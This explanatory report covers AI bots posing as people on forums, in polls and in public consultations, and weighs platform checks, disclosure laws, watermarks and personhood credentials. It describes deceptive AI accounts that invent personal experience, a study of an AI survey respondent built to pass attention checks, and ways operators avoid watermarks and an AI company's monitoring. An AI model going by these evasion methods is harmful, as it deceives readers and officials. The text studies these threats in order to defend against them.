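Reddit has a strong commercial reason to remove bots. Of its $726 million in revenue in the last quarter of 2025, $690 million came from advertisers, who pay to reach people. It also licenses its discussions to AI companies, which want human opinions. But strict checks could drive members away, and several users threatened to leave if Reddit required identity documents. Any site that reports its user count to investors may also be reluctant to search thoroughly for bots in that count.

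The other companies have mixed interests too. Hutchinson points out that X had introduced its own bot accounts, based on the Grok chatbot. Meta sells a different verification badge by subscription. In internal documents that Reuters published in 2025, Meta estimated that its platforms showed users about 15 billion higher-risk scam advertisements a day. These interests are a good reason to want outside evidence that the new checks work, though they don't show that the companies are insincere about them.

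There is hardly any evidence that checking whether accounts are human reduces spam. Engadget's *Reddit to combat AI with more AI* (2026) reports Reddit's claim that users saw 20% less spam from January to March 2026 than in the previous three months. Global Dating Insights (2026) describes the same 20% as a fall from the previous year. Either way, Reddit's human checks can't have caused much of the fall, because Reddit announced them six days before the end of March. Reddit credits its automated systems, which use language models to look for coordinated behaviour.

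Counts of removed accounts don't measure success either. The 42,000 accounts X removed could be most of its chatbots or a small fraction of them, and a rising count can mean better detection or more bots. A platform could learn more by checking a random half of its suspicious accounts immediately and the rest a month later, then comparing how much spam each group posted during that month. It could also publish how many accounts it checked, how many passed and how many people won an appeal. Reddit, X and Meta don't appear to have published any such results.

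### Laws that make bots identify themselves

California has had a bot disclosure law since July 2019. It forbids using a bot to mislead someone in California about its artificial identity with intent to deceive them about a message's content in order to sell something or influence a vote in an election. Operators avoid liability by clearly disclosing that the account is a bot. The law defines a bot as an automated account where all or substantially all of the posts or actions are not the result of a person.

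These conditions exclude most of the cases in earlier sections. The Zurich accounts were trying to change opinions on a forum, not to sell anything or win an election, and a person reviewed each of their comments. The emails about gas furnaces concerned an agency board's vote, not an election. Even when the law applies, a prosecutor has to identify the operator and prove intent.

The law sets no penalty of its own and gives people who were deceived no express right to sue, so enforcement falls mainly to public prosecutors under California's general law on unfair business practices. The state's attorney general isn't known to have brought any cases under it, possibly because companies comply, nobody looks for violations, or the cases are too hard to prove. There is no evidence that the law has deterred anonymous operators.

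Since 2 August 2026, Article 50(1) of the EU's AI Act has required providers of AI systems that interact directly with people to design them so that those people know they are dealing with AI by the time the interaction begins, regardless of the provider's intent. The rule exempts cases where this is obvious to a reasonably observant person and some systems that the police use to investigate crime. A provider is whoever develops a system and puts it on the market or into use under their own name. Somebody who builds an agent to run fake accounts might count as a provider, but an authority would have to identify them before it could enforce the rule.

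Separately from the duty to add machine-readable marks, Article 50(4) requires deployers to disclose that text is AI-generated if they publish it to inform the public on matters of public interest. Deployers are people and organisations that use an AI system for anything other than personal, non-professional purposes. They needn't disclose this if the text has had human review or editorial control, and a person or organisation takes editorial responsibility for publishing it.

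The exception makes sense for a newspaper because readers can complain to an editor or sue the publisher, whether a person or an AI wrote the article. It is easier to abuse on a forum, where a campaign could pay someone to skim each comment, then claim that a human had reviewed it. That claim should fail if the comment appears under an invented resident's name, because no real person is openly taking responsibility. It is also unclear how many forum comments count as text published to inform the public. A private citizen who posts a chatbot's opinion as a hobby has no duty under Article 50(4).

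Newer US state laws mostly protect customers and users of chatbots:

- **Utah (2024, amended in 2025):** A business using generative AI with consumers has to disclose it if someone clearly asks. Members of licensed professions must volunteer the information in high-risk conversations, such as those involving medical or financial advice.
- **Maine (2025):** Businesses may not use a chatbot in a way that could make a reasonable consumer think it is a person, unless they clearly disclose that it isn't.
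- **New York (2025):** The operator of an AI companion must remind users that it isn't human at the start of a conversation and at least every three hours if they continue.
- **California (2026):** The operator of a companion chatbot must disclose that it is AI if a reasonable person could be misled, and must give known minors regular reminders. People harmed by a violation can sue, which they have no express right to do under the 2019 law.

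These laws are easier to enforce because the companies have names, addresses and customers who can complain, but the laws do little to help someone reading an argument between strangers.

China's rules go much further. Since September 2025, services that generate content with AI have had to attach visible labels in many cases and put hidden ones in the file's metadata. Users must declare any AI-generated content they post. Platforms must check for the hidden label and warn readers when they find one. If they find no hidden label but the user has declared the content, they mark it as possibly AI-generated. If there is no label or declaration but the platform detects other traces of AI, it marks the content as suspected of being AI-generated.

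The "suspected" label at least expresses some doubt, but it depends on detection, which will mislabel some people's own writing. China also requires platforms to verify users' real identities. This makes it much easier to punish someone who hides a bot, but the same records can identify someone who criticises the government.

### "Counterfeit people" and anonymous speakers

In *The Problem With Counterfeit People* (The Atlantic, 2023), the philosopher Daniel Dennett called for a general ban on AI systems that pass for people. He compared them with forged banknotes. Societies punish counterfeiters severely because forgery damages trust in all money, including genuine notes, and he argued that fake people damage trust between strangers in the same way. He wanted penalties for those who make fake people or pass them on, and liability for technology companies. He also proposed hidden marks that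 devices could recognise, as many copiers recognise banknotes.

His argument explains why deception matters even when a fake account persuades nobody. Once people know that any stranger might be a machine, they are less likely to believe a real trauma counsellor on r/changemyview. Unlike California's law, his ban would also cover conversations that have nothing to do with sales or elections.

But banknotes are easier to protect, because one authority issues them and can tell banks what a genuine one looks like. People have no such issuer, and a forum post has no physical features to check. Hidden marks in AI-generated text don't solve this, since operators can remove them or use models that don't add them. A ban would therefore mostly affect companies that can be found and sued, though it might still be worthwhile if it stopped them from selling agents designed to pose as people.

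American law also protects anonymous speakers. In 1988 Margaret McIntyre handed out unsigned leaflets against a school tax in Ohio, and the state fined her $100 because they didn't carry her name and address. The Supreme Court held in *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995) that the First Amendment protects the decision to publish political leaflets anonymously. A person who expresses opinions through a bot could argue that the state can't require a label on the account, just as it couldn't require a name on McIntyre's leaflets.

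The comparison isn't very close, because the label "automated" doesn't identify anybody. McIntyre could have written "a person wrote this" on her leaflets without any risk. A label can still interfere with some legitimate speech, such as posts by a satirical bot that are funny only if readers take a moment to work out what it is.

Enforcement is a more serious difficulty. Lamo and Calo argued in *Regulating Bot Speech* (2019) that a duty to label bots can threaten the anonymity of people too. If the authorities or a platform suspect that an unlabelled account is a bot, its owner may have to show that she is human, and the simplest way is to reveal who she is. The first version of California's bill would have made platforms investigate reports of unlabelled bots. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objected that people would use such reports to silence each other, and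 legislators removed the requirement.

How a state enforces the law matters more for anonymity than the requirement to label bots. Prosecutors can build a case against a bot operator from payments and server records, without asking other speakers to prove they are human. A law that makes platforms remove every suspicious account would put that burden of proof on innocent people. Credentials that hide the holder's name would reduce the burden, but only for people who can get them.

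### What a label does to readers

Disclosing that a caller is a chatbot can sharply reduce sales. In *Machines vs. Humans*, Luo, Tong and colleagues (2019) randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers of a financial company to receive a sales call from a chatbot or a human worker. Chatbots that didn't identify themselves as bots sold as much as skilled workers and four times as much as inexperienced ones. When the chatbot said it was a bot at the start of the call, purchases fell by almost 80%. This gives businesses a strong reason not to disclose unless the law requires it.

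Labels seem to have much less effect on political arguments. For *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), Gallegos, Shani and colleagues showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about a policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They told some participants that an expert AI model had written it, told others that a human policy expert had, and told the rest nothing about the author. The messages moved opinions by an average of 9.7 percentage points. Nearly 95% of people who saw a label believed it, but the labels had no significant effect on how far people changed their minds, how accurate they thought the message was or whether they would share it.

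The experiments differ in several ways, but one likely explanation for their different results is that a customer can end a call from a machine, while a reader who has finished an argument has already taken it in. An argument can also be good regardless of who made it. Gallegos and colleagues didn't test invented personal experience, where a label ought to matter more because a machine can't have had the experiences it describes. Their result is therefore weak evidence about accounts like the supposed trauma counsellor on Reddit.

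Labels can also make people distrust accurate information. *People Are Skeptical of Headlines Labeled as AI-Generated* (Altay and Gilardi, 2024) reports two experiments with 4,976 people in the United States and Britain. An AI label made headlines seem less accurate and made people less willing to share them, whether they were true or false and whether a human or an AI had written them. The effect was a third as large as that of labelling a headline false. Participants assumed that the label meant AI had done everything, so people who had used a chatbot only to tidy up their own text would face the same distrust. A label that describes what the AI did might reduce this distrust.

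In *AI-Mediated Communication*, Jakesch, French and colleagues (2019) asked people how much they trusted Airbnb hosts after reading their profiles. Participants distrusted hosts with supposedly AI-written profiles only when they thought they were seeing a mixture of AI and human writing. Forums that label some accounts create this kind of mixture.

Labelling some accounts may also make the others look more trustworthy than they are. *The Implied Truth Effect* (Pennycook, Bear and colleagues, 2020) reports an experiment with more than 5,000 people in which putting warnings on some false news headlines made participants more likely to believe the false headlines without warnings. Nobody appears to have tested whether bot labels have the same effect, but Reddit's advice to assume that every unlabelled account is human makes it more likely. This would benefit bots whose operators ignored the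 labelling rule.

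## How do watermarks, credentials and platform rules compare?

None of these measures works against every kind of fake participant, and some mostly catch people who have done nothing wrong. Five cases show the differences:

1. An operator abroad runs fake accounts with an open-weight model.
2. A campaign writes its posts with a hosted chatbot such as ChatGPT.
3. A person uses AI to translate or polish their own opinion.
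4. A campaign pays real people, each with a genuine personhood credential, to post its views.
5. A firm submits comments in the names of real people who haven't agreed to them.

In the third case, a good measure would leave the person alone. The table also includes monitoring by AI companies, which can see what customers type into a hosted chatbot.

| Measure | Open-weight model abroad | Hosted chatbot | AI translation or polish | Paid people | Borrowed names |
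| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Watermark | No mark to find | Works on long, unedited text if the company marks it | Flags a translation, may miss light polishing | No effect if they write their own posts | No effect on text that people wrote |
| Style detector | Weak on short posts and fine-tuned models | Strong on long posts | Likely to flag a translation | No effect if they write their own posts | No effect on text that people wrote |
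| Personhood credential | Limits the number of accounts | Limits the number of accounts | No obstacle to anyone who has one | Everyone passes | Limits the number of senders, but not whose names they use |
| Liveness check | Slows large operations | Slows large operations | The person passes, with some trouble | Everyone passes | Checks the sender instead of the person named |
| Bot-labelling rule | Hard to enforce | Enforceable if the authorities can find the operator | Usually doesn't apply | Doesn't apply | Doesn't apply if staff send the comments |
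| Sponsor-naming rule | Hard to enforce | Enforceable if the authorities can find the operator | Doesn't apply | Reveals the payer if people obey | Reveals the client, but not whether anyone consented |
| AI company's monitoring | No effect | Can expose the whole operation | The company can read the person's draft | Covers only what they type into its chatbot | Covers only what staff type into its chatbot |

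An operator who runs an open-weight model avoids any safeguard that depends on an AI company, and American law reaches few operators abroad. The Regulatory Review's *The Regulatory Vacuum in AI-Amplified Influence Operations* describes how the US Justice Department disrupted a Kremlin-backed bot farm in 2024, but calls such enforcement reactive and case by case. European law puts some of the burden on platforms, which are easier to find than operators. The largest platforms must assess the risk of coordinated manipulation every year and give approved researchers access to data.

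An operator who uses a hosted chatbot is more exposed, because the company that runs it can see the instructions as well as the finished posts. But OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) warns that operators may use different models at different stages of their work, so one company may see only part of a campaign.

Credentials give little protection against a firm that submits comments under other people's names, because they don't confirm who the holder is. A firm with 20 employees could use the employees' credentials to send 20 comments under any 20 names. It couldn't send 20,000, but someone would still have to ask the 20 people named whether they had agreed.

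Checking the text doesn't help either when people wrote it. In 2026 OpenAI exposed a Russia-linked operation built around the website of a supposed research institute, which carried academic work the operators had copied and misattributed. *The influence operation that ran on borrowed reputations*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, reports that the institute listed at least three of the council's current and former experts as affiliates, and that none of them had heard of it. Even a perfect AI detector would not have flagged the copied papers, because scholars had written them.

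The measures also depend on different people and harm different people when they go wrong:

| Measure | What it identifies | Who must cooperate | Privacy cost | Who it wrongly accuses or shuts out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Watermark | Words that a particular company's model chose | The AI company | Low, unless its keys identify customers | People who translate or polish with AI |
| Style detector | Text that resembles machine writing | The forum | Low, though a detector firm may see the posts | People whose style resembles a chatbot's |
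| Personhood credential | A credential not yet used for an account there | Issuers, forums and users | Low at the forum, higher at the issuer | People without the right documents or device |
| Liveness check | Apparently, a living person at a device | The platform and the account holder | High for a selfie video, lower for a phone's own face check | People who look automated and can't or won't take the test |
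| Bot-labelling rule | Accounts whose operators admit to automation | The operator | Low, unless suspects have to prove they are human | People whom others accuse of running unlabelled bots |
| Sponsor-naming rule | The payer that the speaker names | The payer and the speaker | High for sponsors who fear retaliation | Small groups that can't risk naming their backers |
| AI company's monitoring | Customers who seem to be running a campaign | The AI company | High, because the company examines conversations | Researchers and campaigners whose work looks similar |

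Labelling and sponsor rules require little of ordinary users, but they rely on the honesty of the people they are meant to expose. Credentials and liveness checks don't rely on an operator's honesty, but they add a step for honest people who want to take part.

### What 10,000 accounts would cost

Many platforms text a code to anyone who opens an account. Vendors sell the use of phone numbers that can receive these codes, and the Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index tracks what they charge. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* gives average prices for the year to July 2025. Nobody appears to have published a comparable price for renting a personhood credential, so the last row assumes $25, the median payment for tasks on the marketplace mentioned earlier, where AI agents hire people.

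| What each account needs | Price each | 300 accounts | 10,000 accounts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| British phone number | $0.10 | $30 | $1,000 |
| American phone number | $0.26 | $78 | $2,600 |
| Japanese phone number | $4.93 | $1,479 | $49,300 |
| Rented credential | $25 (assumed) | $7,500 | $250,000 |

When the Cambridge researchers tried to verify fake American Facebook accounts, they succeeded 21% of the time with phone numbers from one large provider and more than 90% of the time with numbers from another. If the operator had to pay for failures too, 10,000 accounts with American numbers would cost about $12,400 at the lower success rate and at most $2,900 at the higher one. Either way, the costs are "absolutely trivial", as Jon Roozenbeek, who co-wrote the study, told The Jerusalem Post.

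Japanese phone numbers cost 19 times as much as American ones, partly because of expensive SIM cards and photo ID rules. That suggests regulation can raise the price of fake accounts without new cryptography. But an operator on Facebook can buy a number from a cheaper country, and most users won't know. The number's origin is harder to hide on WhatsApp and Telegram, where the number is visible.

If the guess that people would rent out a credential for $25 is right, 10,000 accounts would cost $250,000 under a credential requirement, about 96 times as much as under a requirement for American phone numbers. If credentials needed monthly renewal and their owners charged each time, a year would cost $3 million. But if the forum accepted credentials from five issuers, the price could fall to $50,000, because 2,000 people could each rent out five credentials for a total of $25.

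Keeping a campaign secret might be harder than renting the credentials. Suppose each person who rents one out has a one in 10,000 chance of telling a journalist, independently of the others. The chance that at least one talks is 63% with 10,000 people and 3% with 300. Credentials therefore make large campaigns expensive and risky, but a company fighting a costly regulation could easily afford $7,500 for 300 apparently separate supporters.

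### When the people are real and the sponsor is hidden

In October 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* described a Russian campaign in Latin America and an Iranian one that invented journalists. According to Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, the Russian operators ran a supposed research platform called the Social Research Center. The local people they recruited apparently "had no idea" who was behind it and did their research in good faith. Much of what the centre published seems to have been original work by these employees.

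Suppose one of the researchers had posted her findings on a forum that required a credential, a selfie video and the name of her employer. She would have passed every check, because she had written the words, had one account and could honestly have named the Social Research Center. Readers still wouldn't have learned that Russians controlled the center, because she didn't know. Her findings might have been accurate, but the people paying for them could decide what she studied and which results to publish.

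Somebody had to investigate the organisation to discover the real sponsor. OpenAI could do this because the operators mostly used ChatGPT to write reports to their superiors, according to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026). They also used AI to make fake material, but that was a minority of the work. If they had written their reports by hand or with a downloaded model, OpenAI would have had much less evidence.

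The Iranian operators published nearly 100 articles in about a dozen outlets under the names of seven invented journalists, using ChatGPT to polish the prose. At the assumed price, renting a credential for each journalist would have cost $175. An editor might have learned from a watermark that a chatbot had worked on an article, but not that its author was invented. The editor would probably have learned more by arranging a video call and asking about the writer's sources.

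OpenAI also found that campaigns that placed stories in established media seemed to reach more people than those that relied on fake social media accounts. OpenAI saw only the operations it caught, so this may not hold generally. But it suggests that limiting the number of accounts would not stop some of the most effective kinds of deception.

### Does AI-assisted speech count as human?

A resident who has a chatbot translate her complaint is in nearly the opposite position to the researchers in Latin America. The chatbot chose her words, but she knows why she is speaking and on whose behalf. Her complaint should count as human discourse for the same reason that testimony through an interpreter is still the witness's. She had something to say, and she can answer questions about it.

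The comparison with an interpreter is imperfect because an interpreter is supposed to add nothing, while a chatbot asked to make a complaint more convincing may add a new argument or invent an example. If the resident reads little English, she may not notice. She could post the original beside the translation so others can compare them, but this helps less if she asked for a stronger argument rather than a faithful translation.

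At the other extreme, someone types "write an objection to this rule" and posts the result unread. They may sincerely oppose the rule, and it is reasonable to count them once in a tally of opponents. But the reasons aren't theirs, and a reader who replies may be rebutting views that nobody holds. A useful test is whether the person would have noticed and objected if the text had said something they didn't believe. No detector can apply this test, because a careful user and a careless one could post the same words.

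A forum might decide to avoid the problem by banning all AI-written text. Take the forum with 500 bots among its 10,000 accounts. Suppose that 10% of the people translate or rewrite their posts with a chatbot that adds a watermark, and that 40% of the bots use such a chatbot. Both figures are invented. If the detector catches 80% of the accounts with marked text and wrongly flags 1% of the others, roughly what OpenAI reported for 200-token passages on psychology, it would flag these accounts:

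| | Accounts | Flagged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People using a marked chatbot | 950 | 760 |
| Other people | 8,550 | 86 |
| Bots using a marked chatbot | 200 | 160 |
| Other bots | 300 | 3 |

Only 16% of the flagged accounts are bots. A better detector wouldn't solve this, because most of the people it flags did use AI. A perfect detector would flag all 950 of those people and 200 bots. It would miss the other 300 bots, because their operators chose models without a watermark.

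The ban would force second-language speakers to write less clearly, find a human translator or keep quiet. It would also affect some disabled people. Adler and colleagues imagine a man who has lost fluent speech and uses an AI version of his own voice on the phone. Companies that filter out AI voices to stop scammers keep flagging his calls. A forum could exempt people like him, but he would have to tell a moderator about his medical condition before joining even an unrelated conversation.

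A ban can still make sense for a small poetry group whose members want to read each other's own attempts. In a public policy debate, though, it may exclude the people a decision affects most. A narrower rule would prohibit invented experiences and require members to take responsibility for what they post, however they wrote it. Moderators would find this rule harder to enforce with software, but it covers what other members need to rely on.

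### Should anyone care where an argument came from?

One could go further and argue that readers should judge arguments by their content, whoever or whatever produced them. Readers who can't tell people from machines will often be wrong about the origin, but they can still examine the reasoning. Attention to origins also gives people an excuse to ignore an awkward point by calling its author a bot.

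This holds for arguments that readers can check for themselves, such as one about an error in a regulator's sums, but not for personal testimony. If a woman says that a new fee would force her to close her bakery, readers can't tell from her comment whether she has one. Her sincerity matters too, because a regulator might look for a compromise that she would accept. An agent posing as a baker has no business to save and will accept whatever its operator wants.

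The number of people who seem to hold a view influences others even when nobody formally counts them. Schroeder and colleagues argue that people change their opinions more in response to what their peers seem to think than to evidence, and that AI agents could exploit this by liking posts as well as writing them. Because a like contains no argument, readers can't judge it as they would a post. Adler and colleagues describe a network of AI accounts that only repost real people's messages, choosing those that suit a political agenda. Even if every message were sincere and true, readers would still get a false picture of what most people think.

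A defender of judging by content could reply that readers should ignore popularity and treat a thousand versions of one argument as a single argument. An official reading submissions for new information can do that, but it's harder for an ordinary forum user because the site may already have ranked posts by likes and replies.

Readers have limited attention even if every post is good. Suppose a discussion has ten comments on each side, and a patient reader reads all 20. An operator then adds 1,000 different, well-reasoned comments supporting one side. If the reader still reads 20, now chosen at random, there is an 82% chance of missing every comment from the other side, even though no single comment has misled anybody. Software that groups similar arguments could help, but the operator could also use software to find new arguments.

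When a platform evaluates content, it decides what others may see, whereas a reader decides only what to believe. Schroeder and colleagues therefore want platforms to look for accounts that falsely appear independent, instead of ruling on whether their posts are true. Readers can then judge the arguments on their merits, while platforms limit how many seemingly independent accounts one operator can run.

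### Which measures work together?

Credentials and coordination analysis work well together. When accounts are nearly free, an operator can post once from each, leaving analysts little to compare. If each account costs $25, the operator has a reason to post more from each one, which gives analysts more posts to search for patterns.

Credentials could also make checks on suspicious accounts less intrusive. A person whom Reddit or X wrongly suspects could present a credential instead of recording a selfie video, as long as people without one had another way to respond. Credentials can complement marks on files too. Adler and colleagues suggest adding a personhood credential to the signed record attached to a photograph, so a photographer could show that a person was involved without giving a name.

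Some of these measures undermine each other when combined. If forums delete every watermarked post, people who would have disclosed their AI use have a reason to switch to an unmarked model and say nothing. A "verified human" badge can also mislead when it appears beside a chatbot's words. The badge may be accurate about the account holder, but many readers will assume that a person wrote the text too. "One account per person" would be a more accurate label.

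The hardest conflict is between protecting privacy and tracing campaigns that use several sites. Adler and colleagues note that credentials might make people harder to track if sites no longer needed their email addresses and phone numbers. Investigators use those details to connect a campaign's accounts on different platforms. If credentials replaced those details, an operator with 300 rented credentials would get the same protection from tracking as everyone else.

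## What happens to public consultations and polls?

When a government publishes a draft rule and asks for comments, its officials are supposed to be looking for things they have missed. A plumber may know that a deadline is impossible to meet, and one plumber who explains why is more useful than a thousand who only object. American law follows this idea by requiring federal agencies to consider the relevant points that commenters raise, though agencies needn't change a rule in response to each one. Officials at the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) told the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, that their legal duties are the same however many comments arrive (*Tax Regulations*, 2026).

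Politicians still cite consultation responses as a measure of public opinion. When ministers announced a ban on disposable vapes in early 2024, the UK government's *Disposable vapes banned to protect children's health* cited the support of "nearly 70% of parents, teachers, healthcare professionals and the general public". That figure came from a consultation that anyone could answer. People aged 75 or over made up 2.4% of the individuals who responded but 8.7% of the population, and people with strong opinions about vaping were presumably more likely to take part. Even if every response was genuine, the figure didn't show that 70% of the public supported the ban. When officials quote such figures, campaigns have a reason to inflate them.

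### Fake comments in bulk

Fake comments were a large problem before language models could write them. In 2017, the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) proposed to repeal its net neutrality rules, which stopped internet providers from blocking or slowing websites or charging companies more for faster delivery. The FCC received more than 22 million comments, and the New York attorney general's office later found that nearly 18 million of them were fake (Arbel, 2021).

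A $4.2 million campaign funded by the broadband industry produced 8.5 million fake comments to the FCC, at about 50 cents each. The campaign hired marketing firms to recruit supporters with gift cards and prize draws, but nearly all of those firms made up the responses, according to the investigators' report, quoted in Common Dreams (2021). The Daily Beast's *The FCC Got 22 Million Comments on Net Neutrality* attributes about 7.7 million fake comments on the other side to a single college student in California. The FCC repealed the net neutrality rules that December, and the investigators concluded that many of the industry's comments had given it "cover" to do so.

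The UK government's 2023 consultation on smoking and vaping received 118,756 responses, and officials rejected 90,835 of them (76%) as the work of bots. *Creating a smokefree generation and tackling youth vaping consultation* (2024) explains that the data didn't fit the path that a person filling in the form by hand would follow, and that many responses were duplicates that arrived rapidly from a few internet addresses. Of the remaining respondents who answered the question on disposable vapes, 79.6% supported restrictions and 18% opposed them.

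Maani and Gilmore calculated in the journal *Tobacco Control* in October 2026 that 81.3% of respondents would have appeared to oppose the restrictions if the department had counted every response. Ministers who cite consultation figures that support their policies would have found that result awkward to dismiss. Not everyone answered every question, and the 81.3% figure fits if about 26,800 genuine respondents answered this one. Roughly 4,800 of them would have been opposed, and adding some 90,800 bot responses gives about 95,600 opposed out of 117,600.

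Nothing shows that anyone used a language model to produce the flagged responses, although several news reports blamed AI, including *Most responses to smoking bill consultation 'generated by AI bots'* (Bowthorpe, 2026). None of the flagged responses contained any free text. Bot Mutiny's *UK Disposable Vapes Consultation* (2026), an account of the study, says that 90,833 of them answered only three questions and that over 99.9% of those opposed the restrictions. A short script can tick three boxes without a language model.

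Maani and Gilmore couldn't check the flagging either. The health department gave them the content of the rejected responses but withheld the technical data. The content makes it very unlikely that 90,833 people each filled in the form independently, but it doesn't rule out a campaign that gave real supporters a link with the answers already filled in. The IP addresses could help show whether that happened, but only the department has them.

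Nobody has established who sent the responses. Maani and Gilmore think the number and consistency of the responses suggest a coordinated campaign, and they point to earlier efforts by the tobacco industry. The consultation required people to declare links to that industry, and 307 did, but 64% of those who answered the question on disposable vapes supported restrictions. The department didn't ask about links to the vaping industry.

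Language models clearly wrote many of the responses to the 2026 consultation on EU tobacco rules, but real people may have sent them. The Dutch broadcaster Pointer ran more than 65,000 responses from 15 countries through the AI detector Pangram, which rated 35% of them, and 71% of the 786 Dutch ones, as almost certainly written entirely by AI. Pointer linked most of the Dutch responses to a writing tool from the tobacco company Philip Morris, which advertised it on posters in tobacco shops. Eunews' *Philip Morris rejects press claims it 'rigged' the EU tobacco consultation* (2026) reports the allegation that the tool offered around 50 ready-made answers, almost all against stricter rules. The company replied that users could edit the text and decide whether to send it.

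Few of those flags are likely to be mistakes. Even if Pangram wrongly flagged 1% of human responses, that would account for at most 650 of the nearly 23,000 flags, though its error rate may be higher in languages other than English. But a smoker who chose and sent one of the tool's answers may well have agreed with it. The Commission would be right to count that smoker as one objector, but not to treat thousands of rewordings of the same few points as separate arguments. The tool also makes it hard to know what its users would have written without the company's suggestions.

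### The air district's vote

The 20,000 emails opposing the Southern California air district's rules on gas heaters carried real names, but the agency couldn't establish how many of the people named had agreed to send them. Three of the five people who answered its enquiry knew nothing about the emails. CiviClick, the firm behind the emails, denies using AI in the campaign, although its chief executive told Takemura that it offers clients AI tools to personalise messages.

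The campaign's effect on the vote is also uncertain. Matt Klink, the consultant who hired CiviClick, said in a sponsored article that the platform "made the ultimate difference", but he had an interest in making his campaign look effective. Agency insiders also thought the emails had almost certainly influenced the board. But the board was under other pressure. Klink said almost 40 local governments had opposed the rules, and Government Technology reports that a federal prosecutor had threatened to go to court to challenge any ban or penalty on gas appliances. About 250 people joined the board's meeting, many of them worried about costs.

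The board rejected the rules 7–5. One changed vote would have produced a tie, so even a small influence could have mattered. The agency had estimated that the rules would prevent about 2,500 early deaths. If letters that residents hadn't sent led the board to misjudge what residents wanted, the harm was much greater than wasted staff time.

Other local authorities have had similar trouble. In the Bay Area, ten people named on emails opposing air-quality rules said they had never sent them. The emails came through Speak4, another platform that advertises AI features. CleanTechnica says the platform was used by the Common Sense Coalition, a group organised by the Bay Area Council, a business association. In North Carolina, two county commissioners replied to emails supporting a gas pipeline and learned that the people named as senders knew nothing about them. CiviClick had worked on that campaign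 too.

### What officials and pollsters fail to notice

Max Weiss, then a Harvard student, tested whether the machine-written comments on a Medicaid waiver described earlier would pass as human. In *Deepfake Bot Submissions to Federal Public Comment Websites Cannot Be Distinguished from Human Submissions* (2019), he describes fine-tuning GPT-2, a language model from that year, on comments about previous waivers. His software then submitted 1,001 comments on Idaho's application over four days. He also recruited 108 people online, trained them on easier examples and asked them to pick out the machine's comments. They classified the comments correctly 49.6% of the time, about as often as if they had guessed.

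Kreps and Kriner (2023) tested whether state legislators reply to AI-written letters as often as to human ones, in *The potential impact of emerging technologies on democratic representation*. They gave GPT-3 examples of letters written by people on six issues, including gun control and abortion, and had it write hundreds more from both the left and the right. In 2020 they sent more than 32,000 emails to over 7,000 state legislators, nearly all of those in the country, choosing at random who received human letters and who received AI ones. On three issues, legislators answered both kinds about equally often. On the other three, they answered the AI letters slightly less often, by around two percentage points on average.

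A reply shows that the office spent some time on the letter, but it doesn't prove that anyone believed the letter was real, because an office may politely answer anything that looks like a constituent's email. The models in both experiments are far weaker than current ones, so officials would probably find today's letters at least as hard to recognise.

Fake respondents are a bigger threat to polls than to consultations, because a poll's only purpose is to count answers. Many pollsters use online panels, whose members answer surveys for small payments. In *The potential existential threat of large language models to online survey research*, Westwood (2025) built an AI respondent to test whether the usual safeguards would stop it. Westwood used a prompt of about 500 words to make a language model answer as a person with a particular age, education, income and politics. Other software imitated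 human reading times, mouse movements, and typing, including mistakes and corrections.

In 6,000 trials, this respondent passed 99.8% of standard attention checks. These are questions meant to catch bots and people who aren't reading, for example by telling them to choose a particular answer. Each survey cost about five cents to complete and might pay a participant $1.50, so someone with no interest in politics could run many such respondents just for the money.

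Westwood calculated that between 10 and 52 fake respondents would have been enough to change who was ahead in seven major national polls before the 2024 US election. So few would have been enough because the leads were small. If 1,500 people answer a poll and one candidate leads by two percentage points, the lead is 30 people. Adding 31 fake supporters of the other candidate would cost $1.55 and reverse the lead.

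This makes polls sound more fragile than they are. A poll of that size has a margin of error of about five points on the lead, so it couldn't show who was ahead in the first place. The greater danger is to averages of many polls. Averaging partly cancels out chance errors, but not the bias from fake respondents who all favour one candidate. If they made up 5% of every sample, they would move the average lead by about five points. Westwood's trials tested only whether an AI respondent would pass the checks within a survey. To add fake respondents at scale, an operator would first have to get hundreds of accounts into panels without the companies noticing.

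### Asking people whether they wrote

The simplest remedy is to contact some of the people named on the comments, but this works only if enough of them reply. Of the 172 people the air district contacted, 167 didn't reply, so the share of the 172 who hadn't sent a letter could be anywhere from under 2% to nearly 99%. Writing to thousands more wouldn't help much if almost all of them also ignored the message. Staff would learn more by telephoning a small random sample and calling back until most people answered.

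If staff ask named commenters whether they sent their letters, a few dozen answers can show that some letters were unauthorised. If one named commenter in ten had not sent the letter in their name, 30 answers from a random sample would include at least one denial 96% of the time. Estimating the share of unauthorised letters to within ten percentage points takes about 100 answers. Staff would have to ask every named commenter to find out which letters are unauthorised.

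Staff also need a way to reach the person named on the letter. The North Carolina commissioners discovered the problem because their replies reached the actual residents. Several of the Southern California emails came from one CiviClick address, so a reply would have gone to the firm. Staff could look for contact details elsewhere, but some residents would object to a regulator searching for their phone numbers because of a comment.

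This remedy adds no step for people who want to comment, so it shuts nobody out, but it can still put people off. A restaurant owner who criticises the agency that inspects her kitchen may not welcome a call asking whether she wrote the letter. Agencies can reduce that risk by choosing whom to call at random from both sides and by stating on the comment form that they may call.

### Verifying people before they comment

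The air district is considering a secure comment portal, which could email each commenter a link to confirm the submission and block hundreds of messages from one address. In Britain, a limit on responses from each internet address might have stopped most of the flood. Maani and Gilmore note that such limits and CAPTCHAs make automated campaigns harder but don't remove the reason for running them.

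A limit on responses from each internet address also affects people who share a connection, for example in a library or a student residence. Stricter checks exclude more people. Requiring an identity document would shut out residents without one and discourage employees who want to criticise their own industry. A personhood credential could hide those employees' names, but not everyone can get one. Bot Mutiny quotes Azzurra Moores of the think tank Demos as saying that every barrier to bots also makes it harder for real people to take part.

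Whether a check is worth losing some genuine respondents depends on how many fake responses it would block. Suppose it puts off one genuine respondent in ten. In the British consultation, it would have put off about 2,800 people but might have blocked more than 90,000 bot responses. Tobacco Tactics' *Tobacco Industry Responses to Public Consultations in the UK* describes a 2024 Scottish consultation on vape regulations that had only 86 respondents. The same check there would have put off eight or nine people and perhaps blocked nothing. An agency could therefore add checks only when responses surge, although late commenters would then face a barrier that earlier ones hadn't.

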